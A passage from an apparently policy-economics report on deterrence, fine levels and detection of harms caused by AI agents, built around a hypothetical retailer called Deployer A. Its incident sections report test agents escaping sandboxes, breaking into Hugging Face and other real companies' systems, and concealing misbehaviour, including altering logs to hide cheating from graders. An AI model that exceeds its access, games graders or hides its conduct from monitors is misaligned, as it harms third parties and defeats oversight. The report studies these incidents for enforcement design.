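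A version of the critical probability also applies to private contracts. In Bauer's model, an AI provider promises to pay its client if work done with AI fails, but the client can collect only if it can prove the failure. If courts enforced payments of up to four times the loss, the client would recover its full losses on average only if it could prove at least one failure in four.

### Turnover as a measure of harm or gain

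The formulas for the right fine include the harm, the saving and the sanction probability, but not turnover. Becker argues that a fine should depend on the total harm and not directly on the offender's income. Bentham took the opposite view, that a fixed sum punishes rich and poor unequally, so the fine should be a set share of the offender's fortune. His argument applies to people, who feel the loss of €100 less as they grow richer, but not to a company that decides only by expected profit. For such a company, large or small, an expected fine of €10 million outweighs a saving of €6 million.

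Bageri and colleagues object to turnover as the base for cartel fines, and much of their argument applies to AI. Companies differ greatly in how much profit they make on a euro of sales. Among firms that the European Commission had fined for price-fixing, they found that sales were 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass and 117.4 times profit at Panasonic. They conclude that two firms with the same illegal gain could face fines that differ by a factor of 20 only because one is at the end of a long supply chain. At these ratios, a fine of 3% of turnover would cost Nippon Electric Glass about nine weeks' profit and Panasonic about three and a half years' profit. Among users of AI agents, supermarkets and travel agencies have high sales and thin margins, while software companies often have lower sales and wider margins. The same percentage fine would therefore take a much larger share of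 a supermarket's profit than of the profit of the software company that sold it the agent.

They also find that if the fine is a share of sales in the affected market, a cartel expecting to continue despite the fines will raise its prices further and sell less. The expected fine works like a sales tax. In one of their simulations, with a 40% chance of a fine equal to 30% of sales, customers lose a further 11% of the benefit they would have had under an ordinary monopoly. The effect would be slight for Deployer A, because a 5% chance of losing 3% of turnover is equivalent to a 0.15% tax.

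A cap based on last year's sales can be too low for a fast-growing AI firm, whose gain from a violation depends on next year's sales. For example, a provider that sold €1 billion of AI services last year and expects to sell €8 billion next year might be able to launch three months earlier by cutting short its safety tests. The early launch would bring forward €2 billion of sales. If a quarter of that were profit, the firm would gain €500 million, but a 3% cap would limit the fine to €30 million. Even if the firm were certain to be fined, the fine would be far less than the gain. For such a firm, the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market matters more than the fine.

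The best argument for basing fines on turnover is that authorities can check it. Sales appear in audited accounts and are hard to hide from investors, tax offices and regulators at once. The harm done by an agent may be recorded only in logs that the firm controls, and estimating what the firm saved on safeguards requires guessing what a careful firm would have spent. Motchenkova and Kort (2006), in *Analysis of current penalty schemes for violations of antitrust laws*, give this difficulty as the reason competition authorities use turnover as a stand-in for illegal gains. Turnover can also be a fair guide to harm when an agent deals with all of a firm's customers. If Deployer A had twice as many shoppers, the same pricing error would have cost them about twice as much in total.

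Bageri and colleagues reply that economists can now estimate illegal profits with reasonable precision. They add that American courts have to do so anyway, because the maximum fine for a cartel is the greatest of $100 million, twice the gain and twice the loss. Their reply is persuasive where good records exist, as with Deployer A, whose order data would show each overcharge to the cent. It is weaker for a leak of personal data or an agent that breaks into another company's servers, because the damage is hard to value.

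A fine tied to harm must also account for how often violations are punished. If the maximum is twice the loss, the expected fine can match the harm only if authorities punish at least half of all violations. For Deployer A, twice the loss would be €40 million, which is less than the 3% cap. If few violations are detected, the law has to allow either a much higher multiple of the loss or the greater of a share of turnover and a multiple of the harm.

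### Why fines cannot rise without limit

If deterrence depends only on the probability of punishment times the fine (p × f), a government could dismiss most of its inspectors and raise fines to compensate. Polinsky and Shavell confirm that, in the simplest version of the theory, the cheapest policy is to set the fine at the offender's entire wealth and punish very few people. Hardly anyone recommends this, and some of the reasons apply to AI agents more strongly than others.

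Stigler's objection concerns marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a greater one. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 "had just as well take $5,000". If every breach of the AI Act cost the maximum, a deployer that had already failed to keep proper logs would have no further reason to stop its agent from doing worse. Fines should therefore rise with harm, as a fine of h/p does. But a low cap also weakens marginal deterrence, because fines stop rising once they reach it. At a sanction probability of 5%, h/p reaches the €60 million maximum when the harm is only €3 million. Deployer A would face the same maximum for €3 million of overcharging as for €300 million, so in this case marginal deterrence is a reason to raise the cap.

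Extreme fines are more dangerous when authorities sometimes punish firms that took proper care. These mistakes also weaken deterrence, because taking care no longer guarantees that a firm will avoid a fine. If a careless Deployer A had a 5% chance of paying €60 million and a careful one had a 1% chance, being careless would add only €2.4 million to its expected penalty, instead of the €3 million it would add if careful firms were never fined. Raising the fine to €75 million would restore the difference, but at a fine of €400 million the careful firm would lose an average of €4 million a year despite taking proper care. It might give up a useful agent or add precautions of little value. Polinsky and Shavell find that firms often take excessive care when they can't be sure how an authority will judge them.

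This problem is more serious when the rule is unclear. Bageri and colleagues cite work by Katsoulacos and Ulph in which the best fine can be zero when firms do not know whether an authority will regard their conduct as harmful, but doubt that this applies to cartels, whose members know they are breaking the law. Some duties on AI agents, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, are almost as clear as the ban on cartels. Others, such as designing a system so that people can oversee it effectively, leave much more room for honest disagreement. Authorities can keep the largest fines for breaches of clear rules and publish examples of adequate care under the vaguer ones.

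Firms that dislike risk are easier to deter, so they need a smaller fine than the formula gives. The risk of a rare but ruinous penalty also puts them under strain that frequent, moderate penalties would avoid. This is a good reason to be gentler with a family shop whose owner has everything invested in it. It matters less for large companies, whose shareholders usually hold many other investments, and Bageri and colleagues treat indifference to risk as the natural assumption for firms. It also matters less for duty-based fines, because a firm that obeys the rule owes nothing unless the authority makes a mistake.

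The multiplier conflicts with the demand for proportionality. Polinsky and Shavell observe that most people judge a punishment's fairness by how bad the act was, not by how likely the offender was to escape. Many judges would see a fine of €400 million for overcharging customers by €20 million as making one retailer pay for nineteen others that got away. The AI Act also requires penalties to be proportionate as well as dissuasive. An authority can answer that the firm gained from the low risk of discovery when it chose to save on safeguards, but a court may still not accept a multiplier of 20. Detecting more violations is a surer solution because it lowers the multiplier. If half of all cases ended in a fine, a fine of €40 million would make Deployer A's expected fine equal to the harm, and that is within the 3% cap.

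Very large fines also hurt people who had no part in the violation. At a profit margin of 3%, Deployer A earns €60 million a year, so a fine of €400 million would take almost seven years' profit. If it closed, its staff would lose their jobs and its suppliers might go unpaid. In Motchenkova and Kort's model of a firm that fixes prices over many years, a fixed fine stops the price-fixing completely only if it is large enough to shut the firm down. A fine that grows with the firm's accumulated illegal gains can stop it in the long run at more moderate levels.

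Bageri and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Buccirossi and Spagnolo, give several replies to the objection that large fines could bankrupt firms. First, a ruinous fine on one firm discourages violations in other industries, and this benefit may outweigh the damage in the firm's own industry. Second, a bankrupt business can often continue under new owners. Third, if firms know that authorities will not bankrupt them, they have a reason to take on more debt so that even a modest fine looks ruinous. The second reply applies better to a shop or a software company than to a hospital group whose patients depend on uninterrupted care. None of these replies helps when a firm lacks the money to pay, since raising a fine above the firm's assets adds no deterrence.

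Finally, the probability of punishment, p, may fall as the fine, f, rises. Polinsky and Shavell mention research suggesting that juries convict less readily when the penalty is severe, and that offenders work harder to avoid discovery. Regulators and appeal courts can be just as reluctant. Bageri and colleagues recount that in 2011 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal substantially cut the fines on members of a construction recruitment cartel, after finding that the competition authority had used the wrong measure of turnover. If doubling a fine halves the chance that it is upheld, the expected penalty does not change.

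This reluctance is a reason to avoid extreme fines, but not to keep ordinary fines low. Polinsky and Shavell wrote in 2005 that American fines on companies for breaking health and safety rules were often tiny compared with the companies' assets and could easily be doubled. They also cite an estimate that monetary penalties on convicted corporations averaged 33% of the harm, though this leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Fines at that level would be too small even if the authorities caught every offender. Prison terms for managers could substitute for larger fines, but Hylton argues that a firm that wants a crime committed can usually raise its employees' pay enough to offset the risk.

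A low p also makes discounts for self-reporting less effective. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, offenders who face a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection expect to pay $100, so they will come forward if the fine for doing so is $99. At the 3% cap and a sanction probability of 5%, Deployer A would have a financial reason to report itself only if the fine for doing so were below €3 million, so halving the fine to €30 million would not be enough.

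In the formula p × f, doubling the fine and doubling the sanction probability have the same effect on Deployer A. But Motchenkova and Kort find that once fines are already large, raising the probability of punishment reduces price-fixing more efficiently than raising its severity. A higher probability also shrinks the multiplier, which makes the right fine easier for a court to accept and a firm to pay.

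## How likely an agent's harm is to be found, traced and punished

The calculations for Deployer A assumed a 5% chance of a sanction. Nobody has measured the real figure for harms done by AI agents, because nobody has counted the harms that go undiscovered. But known cases show where enforcement tends to fail between the harm and the payment of a fine, and economists' estimates of how much corporate fraud and price-fixing stays hidden give a rough idea of what to expect.

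### Seven links between a harm and a paid fine

Besides noticing, tracing, proving, fining and collecting, two further steps are easy to overlook. Someone has to report the harm to an authority, and the authority has to open an investigation. The sanction probability is then the product of seven chances:

**p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇**

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have. If every step succeeds half the time, about 3% of violations are punished when there are five steps, and less than 1% when there are seven. The table uses invented but more optimistic figures for the overcharging by Deployer A's agent.

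| Step | Chance of success | Violations still on course for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the overcharging | 60% | 60% |
| They trace it to Deployer A's agent | 90% | 54% |
| They report it to an authority | 50% | 27% |
| The authority investigates | 40% | 11% |
| It proves a breach | 80% | 9% |
| It imposes a fine | 70% | 6% |
| Deployer A pays | 90% | 5% |

With these figures, about 95 violations in 100 go unpunished. Doubling any one factor doubles p, so the steps with the lowest probabilities have the most room to raise it. If the authority investigated 80% of reports instead of 40%, p would rise to about 11%, just above the 10% at which a fine at the 3% cap would lead Deployer A to buy its safeguards. If somebody noticed every case of overcharging but nothing else changed, p would reach only 9%.

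Multiplying average success rates can mislead, because a harm that is easy to notice is often also easy to trace and prove. Suppose half of all harms are easy to notice and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half are hard to notice and pass each step 10% of the time. The average at every step is 50%, which suggests a p of 3%. But 59% of the easily noticed harms and almost none of the others end in a paid fine, or about 30% overall. A fine based on that 30% would be too small to deter a firm whose agent does harm that is hard to notice.

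### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of their agents' intrusions during tests of how well their models could hack. The accounts show who noticed what, and when.

In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first signs to training runs in May. The company had cut most agents off from the open internet but let them fetch software from an internal server. Agents began leaving messages for one another on the server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and those on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the server failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it,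 reported the flaw to its maker and resumed the tests on 7 July.

By 8 July agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face noticed within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits monitoring software that uses AI to separate real threats from routine noise. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but not which model was behind it or who was running it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

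OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI had another alert, this time about agents' activity inside its own systems, and staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July. By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

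Hugging Face noticed the harm quickly but could not trace it. OpenAI, the company responsible, traced it while looking into something else. The police might have traced it without OpenAI's help, since the name of one of OpenAI's servers appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. An operator that ran its agents through rented, anonymous machines would have left the police less evidence.

Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped to investigate. Its analysts had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work. The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours instead of days. A small business with no AI engineers would have struggled to do the same.

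OpenAI states that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. An alert did sound two weeks before the breach, but staff let the test continue because they did not see how serious it was, so more alerts raise p only if somebody recognises what they mean.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

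OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three intrusions into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

In each case the instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning identified the company as real, but it continued the attack. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public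 library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had found all three intrusions by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. PyPI's security software had detected and automatically removed the booby-trapped package, but Anthropic learned only from the review that its model was responsible. Without that review, p for these intrusions would probably have been close to zero.

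A routine spot check would almost certainly have missed them. The three intrusions took up six runs in all. If a reviewer had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

**1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%**

The reviewer would have had to read about 15,400 runs for an even chance of finding an intrusion. The estimate also assumes that the reviewer would recognise one in a long technical record. Anthropic instead searched every run for signs of internet access and had its answer within two days. Random checks are a poor way to find rare and serious events. A directed search works much better, but somebody has to know what to search for, and Anthropic learned that from a competitor's accident.

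Both companies made their disclosures before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine model providers began. Their openness is therefore weak evidence of how willing a firm would be to search its records and publish what it found if that could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover.

### Incidents that reach the record

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and did something to conceal it. None of the agents disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR judges that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied".

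The 44 incidents include only those that somebody caught. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 21 from safety documents that Anthropic published with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as agents improve. On 6 October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach describes models that tried to alter their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, though no attempt OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read. Later in October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found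 several new weaknesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed records of what their agents do, but many other firms may not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents on 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025. For 12 of them, users could not monitor usage or were notified only when they hit a limit. For 25, the developers had published no internal safety results. Because the researchers relied on public information and developers' replies, some of these agents may have undisclosed safeguards, but a victim or inspector without inside access starts with the same public information.

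Tracing harm to an AI agent is especially hard. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default of disclosing that they are AI. Only seven had published stable identifiers that would let a website recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary web browsers. A website owner who finds fraudulent orders may therefore be unable to tell whether a person or an agent placed them, as Staufer also says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

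Even after a victim has identified the agent, it may still be unclear who is responsible for it. Staufer and colleagues describe business platforms, such as HubSpot's, on which customers build their own agents. If such an agent did harm, an authority might have to investigate both the platform and the customer to find out which of them broke a rule.

Some companies do not know which agents they are running. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports a survey in which 68% of organisations were highly confident that they could see all their agents, but 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. About 65% had had at least one incident involving an agent, and 61% of those had suffered data exposure. The survey questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI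 agents*. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents, commissioned it and stands to gain from alarming results. The summary also does not show how serious a typical incident was, so the 65% figure is weak evidence of how often agents do real damage. The gap between confidence and discovery is more informative, because respondents were admitting something that reflected badly on them.

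### Detection rates for fraud and cartels

Economists have found ways to estimate how much of other kinds of corporate misconduct goes undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its former clients had to find new auditors, while regulators, investors and journalists watched them closely. If these companies were no more dishonest than others, the extra fraud found among them would show how much usually stays hidden. Investigators found three times as much as at other companies, according to University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. The researchers infer that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year.

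The estimated share of frauds that are detected varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for the kind that auditors uncover to 52% for cases that led to enforcement by the US securities regulator. The estimate of a third is more likely to be too high than too low, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds.

Estimates for cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices, are similar or lower. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, a study by the Spanish competition authority (CNMC), cites Bryant and Eckard (1991), who put the annual probability of detection at 13% to 17% in the United States. Combe and co-authors (2008) estimated about 13% a year for cartels that the European Commission had punished. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasted six years would have a 62% chance of being caught. But both studies used only cartels that authorities had already caught, which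 were probably easier to catch. Published estimates for all cartels mostly lie between 10% and 33%.

Davies and Ormosi estimated harm instead of counting cases. On their cautious assumptions, authorities detect at most a third of the harm that cartels do.

These are detection rates, and the sanction probability p also depends on the later steps. If a third of agents' harms came to light and tracing, proving, fining and collecting payment each succeeded half the time, p would be 2%. If those four steps each succeeded 80% of the time, p would be 14%. Deployer A, whose critical probability is 10% under a 3% cap, would profit from leaving out safeguards at 2% but not at 14%.

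Agents' harms may come to light more often than fraud does, or less often. Software records each step, while people who fix prices try not to leave records. An agent's mistake is seldom deliberate, so the firm may have no plan for hiding it. But listed companies must have their accounts audited every year, and most firms that use agents have no such duty. Shareholders who lose money through fraud also have lawyers and a clear reason to sue, which many victims of an agent would lack.

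Researchers could eventually estimate the detection rate for agents directly. Ormosi, in *A tip of the iceberg?*, adapted a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then see how many of a second catch carry the mark. Suppose inspectors found 40 harmful incidents involving agents, users separately reported 30, and six appeared on both lists. Inspectors would have found six of the 30 incidents users reported, or a fifth. If their 40 were also about a fifth of all incidents, the total would be about 200, of which 64 are known. The method fails if one list draws on the other. If inspectors mostly followed up users' reports, the overlap would be large and the method would underestimate the number of undetected incidents.

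### Authorities with few investigators

An authority that learns of a harm still needs staff to investigate it. The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 people in 2026, and in September the office sent requests for information to more than 30 recipients. National authorities will handle most cases against deployers, but many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. American agencies have similar trouble. Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) argues that Congress does not give them the money they need for effective civil enforcement.

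Proof depends heavily on evidence that the firm holds. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, with access that the company had agreed to give. The Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand such access and fine a provider that refuses. It still needs people who can read the material, and OpenAI's own review covered millions of model runs.

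Collecting a fine can take years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its GDPR fines passed €4 billion when it fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025. By early 2026 it had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Companies had challenged most of the rest in court, and under Irish law the commission cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. WhatsApp's appeal against a €225 million fine from 2021 was still before the EU courts more than four years later.

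The companies may eventually pay more than the 0.5%, since courts may uphold many of the fines. But delay alone makes a fine cheaper. If Deployer A could earn 8% a year on its money, a €60 million fine paid five years after the decision would cost it the equivalent of about €41 million at the time of the decision. A firm that expects a long appeal will therefore discount the fine even if it expects to lose.

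Larger fines can also lead an authority to inspect less. In the simplest model of inspections, a firm saves s by breaking a rule and pays f if an inspector comes, while each inspection costs the authority c and each violation it catches is worth b to it. The firm would comply if the authority always inspected, making inspections wasteful, but would break the rule if the authority never did, making them worthwhile again. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the authority inspects with probability s/f and the firm breaks the rule with probability c/b.

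In this model, the inspection rate equals the critical probability. Deployer A would be inspected 10% of the time with a fine of €60 million and 5% of the time with a fine of €120 million, but it would break the rule equally often in both cases. Violations would fall only if inspections became cheaper or the authority cared more about catching violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments that partly support the model. Higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders also responded to them more than the model predicts. An authority can keep higher fines from reducing inspections by committing in advance to a fixed number, whatever it expects to find.

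### When more monitoring does not reduce harm

Authorities could use AI to search for violations, which would raise detection without many more staff. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a firm that can respond to being caught by changing its conduct just enough that the authority has to detect it again. Because the law limits the penalty, the firm in their model complies from the start, does harm until the authority recognises it, or keeps redesigning the violation after each penalty.

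A simplified example with invented figures shows why a small increase in monitoring can fail. Suppose Deployer A saves €0.5 million a month by leaving out safeguards and pays a €4 million fine for each detected violation. For another €1 million, it can change its agent so that the overcharging takes a new form. The first version is profitable if it saves more than €4 million before detection, and each later version is profitable if it saves more than €5 million.

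| Chance of detection each month | Average saving per version | What Deployer A does | Cases in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €25 million | Redesigns after every fine | About 2 |
| 5% | €10 million | Redesigns after every fine | 6 |
| 8% | €6.3 million | Redesigns after every fine | About 10 |
| 11% | €4.5 million | Stops after the first fine | 1 |
| 15% | €3.3 million | Complies from the start | 0 |

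As the monthly chance of detection rises from 2% to 8%, the authority's caseload quadruples while customers lose as much as before. The harm falls only once the chance passes 10%, and then sharply. An authority that had raised detection from 2% to 8% might conclude that monitoring was useless, when a little more would have ended the problem. Jin and colleagues describe the same threshold in their model, and add that it rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. In the simplified version, a redesign that cost €0.25 million instead of €1 million would move the threshold from 10% to about 12%.

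A higher penalty would lower the threshold. With a fine of €10 million instead of €4 million, Deployer A would stop redesigning at a monthly chance of about 5%. A larger cap would therefore help an authority that can't afford enough monitoring to reach the threshold. The model fits a firm that knowingly adapts. A deployer that corrects one pricing error and then accidentally introduces another when it updates its agent would create the same stream of cases, but help with testing would be more useful there than a larger fine.

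A shortage of staff to check alerts can also limit detection. Suppose an authority uses AI to screen 100,000 firms, of which 1,000 are breaking the rules. The software flags 90% of the violators and, by mistake, 5% of the other firms, which makes 5,850 flags. If staff can review 1,000 of them, they will find about 154 real violations. Flagging every violator, with the same 5% of mistakes, would raise this only to 168. Cutting the mistakes to 1%, while still flagging 90% of violators, would raise it to about 476. Jin and colleagues conclude more generally that when human review is scarce, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the power to detect violations.

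### Ways to raise the sanction probability

Investigators first need logs to trace and prove a harm. In late July, Anthropic found intrusions from April only because it had kept the records of its test runs. If it had deleted them after 60 days, it would have missed the April cases. The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems will require firms to keep logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough to find those intrusions. The requirement will not apply to a sales agent such as Deployer A's.

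Identifiers would help victims trace an agent to its provider. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to each request it sent. A website can confirm where the request came from by checking the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. The signature shows which company's agent made a purchase, though not necessarily which customer was using it. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in were using other people's credentials. Identifiers are useful against errors by agents working through their normal channels, and these errors probably cause most everyday harm.

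A duty to report serious incidents shifts the burden of finding them from the authority to the firm, which usually learns of a problem first. The AI Act already requires this of providers of the most advanced models. The duty works only if failing to report an incident leaves a firm worse off than reporting it, so the authority still needs some way to discover unreported incidents.

Employees can help bring an agent's harms to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed more of them than investors, auditors or the securities regulator did. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive a financial reward. Access matters even more with AI agents, because few people outside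 the firm can see an agent's logs. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it does not pay them. A reward set as a share of a turnover-based fine would be large, and the authority would pay nothing unless it collected the fine.

Regular audits can find missing safeguards before any harm occurs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the chance of catching any particular fault at 32% if an auditor checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time (8/20 × 80%). Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to 69%, assuming the auditor picks the eight controls at random each time. If the auditor checks the same eight every year, a firm that knows this can neglect the other 12 without these audits catching it. An automated test that covered all 20 controls with the same accuracy would catch the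 fault 80% of the time in a single year.

Auditors also need an incentive to be thorough. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which governments pay private auditors to check AI companies but cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. Good auditing costs more, and companies can see how thorough their auditor is before deciding how careful to be. Paying auditors for each violation they catch fails in this model because companies behave well under a thorough auditor, who then finds nothing and earns nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing in thoroughness, and companies become careless again. The paper recommends paying auditors for every audit unless evidence emerges that they missed unsafe conduct they should have found.

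This rule works only if somebody discovers what the auditor missed, and Bova et al. accept that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. The government could recheck a sample of audits. The auditor would then face the same calculation as Deployer A. If careful work on a flawed system costs €50,000 more than careless work, and the government rechecks one audit in ten, the auditor must stand to lose at least €500,000 for missing the flaw. Many audits earn less than that, so the penalty would have to include the loss of future work, for example through suspension of the auditor's licence.

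## Small harms spread over many people

A wholesaler that lost €20 million to Deployer A's agent would notice, call its lawyers and probably recover the money. If the agent took the same amount from 4 million shoppers, €5 from each, there might never be a lawsuit.

### Why few people pursue €5

A receipt shows what a shopper paid, so an extra €5 stands out only to somebody who remembers the list price. A shopper who does notice still has to decide whether to act. One who thinks only of money will complain if

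**r × L > c**

where L is the loss, r is the chance of getting it back and c is the cost of trying, including time. If half an hour of forms and emails is worth €6 to the shopper, a loss of €5 is not worth pursuing even when a refund is certain. Economists call this rational apathy. Van den Bergh and Visscher (2008), in *The Preventive Function of Collective Actions for Damages in Consumer Law*, give it as one reason why private lawsuits deter too little. Another is that consumers may not know that a firm has broken the law.

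Some people complain anyway, out of anger or principle. If one customer in 10,000 does, Deployer A receives 400 complaints, which account for €2,000 of a €20 million harm. It can refund all 400 as isolated mistakes, and a customer with a refund has little reason to write to a regulator. If Deployer A sells in 20 countries, each national authority would hear from at most 20 of these customers on average, among thousands of people complaining about other problems, such as late parcels.

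The shopper's decision hardly depends on the total harm, because L and c are the same whether 4,000 or 4 million other people also lost €5. Every later step depends on people noticing and reporting their losses, so p can stay low while the harm grows.

Agents that shop on a person's behalf could make matters worse or better. Meta launched one, Muse, in Britain on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026) responded that consumer law applies to it. A person who lets an agent do the buying may never look at the price. The bank can't easily help, because it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (*Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). But an agent could also check every receipt against the list price and ask for the refund itself, which would bring c close to zero. If 1% of Deployer A's customers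 had such an agent, the company could face 40,000 complaints instead of 400. That assumes the agent serves its user well. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents without any agreement between them, and consumers lose.

### Hidden fees, hard cancellations and coordinated prices

The best-documented cases of small, widespread harm come from ordinary websites. Between April and December 2025, two driving schools owned by the AA, a British motoring company, left a compulsory £3 booking fee out of the prices they first showed online. More than 80,000 learners paid it. In April 2026 the CMA fined the AA £4.2 million and ordered it to refund over £760,000, about £9 for each customer. In June it fined the ticket site StubHub nearly £900,000 for hiding compulsory fees and ordered refunds for more than 50,000 buyers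 (Young, 2026, *StubHub stung for nearly £900k*).

A 2023 British government study found such fees at 46% of online businesses and estimated that they cause between £595 million and £3.5 billion in extra spending a year. They are also easy to prove because anyone who goes through the checkout sees the same page, whereas an agent might overcharge in one conversation and not in the next.

Design can also make it hard for customers to stop paying. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, accused the cash advance app Cleo AI of advertising larger and faster advances than customers got and of obstructing people who tried to cancel, and settled the case for $17 million. Same-day advances carried a $3.99 fee, which the company sometimes disclosed only in a footnote, according to the National Law Review. The complaint concerned the company's advertising and cancellation rules,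 and no autonomous agent was at fault.

Price coordination is harder to notice than a hidden fee, because no list shows what the price would have been without it. A driver who buys 1,000 litres of petrol a year and pays two cents too much per litre loses €20 a year. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a group of Californians filed a proposed class action alleging that petrol station operators, including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, had used an AI pricing tool to inflate prices. The allegation is not evidence that the tool inflated prices.

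In simulations, pricing programs can learn to collude. Calvano and co-authors found in 2020 that simple programs learning by trial and error can come to hold prices above the competitive level, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reviews research finding that agents built on language models also collude, and may do so sooner. But most of these experiments put identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, and real deployments are too recent for public data at scale. The results are therefore most worrying where rival shops buy the same pricing agent from the same provider. Even then, competition law may not cover the harm, because it generally punishes agreements and concerted practices, and agents that learned separately to keep prices high may have engaged in neither.

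Published cases of agents harming customers mostly involve invented rules. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor were logged out when they switched computers. An AI support agent told them that a subscription covered only one device, but the company had no such policy. Some users cancelled, and a founder apologised within days. Each user had lost very little, and the pattern came out because the victims were programmers who compared the replies on public forums, whereas four million shoppers at an online retailer have no such forum.

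### Counting by case, by violation or by practice

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot wrongly promised a bereavement discount. Courts and regulators have since made other companies pay for policies their chatbots made up, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The Canadian order covered only one passenger, so if the chatbot had told a thousand others the same thing, they would have had to bring their own claims.

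The size of a penalty therefore depends on what the authority or court counts. The table applies three counting rules to Deployer A. The amounts for penalties without a turnover-based cap are invented.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Penalty | Compared with the €20 million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per proved case | 400 complaints × €1,000 | €400,000 | 2% |
| Per violation, across all victims | 4 million overcharges × €100 | €400 million | 20 times |
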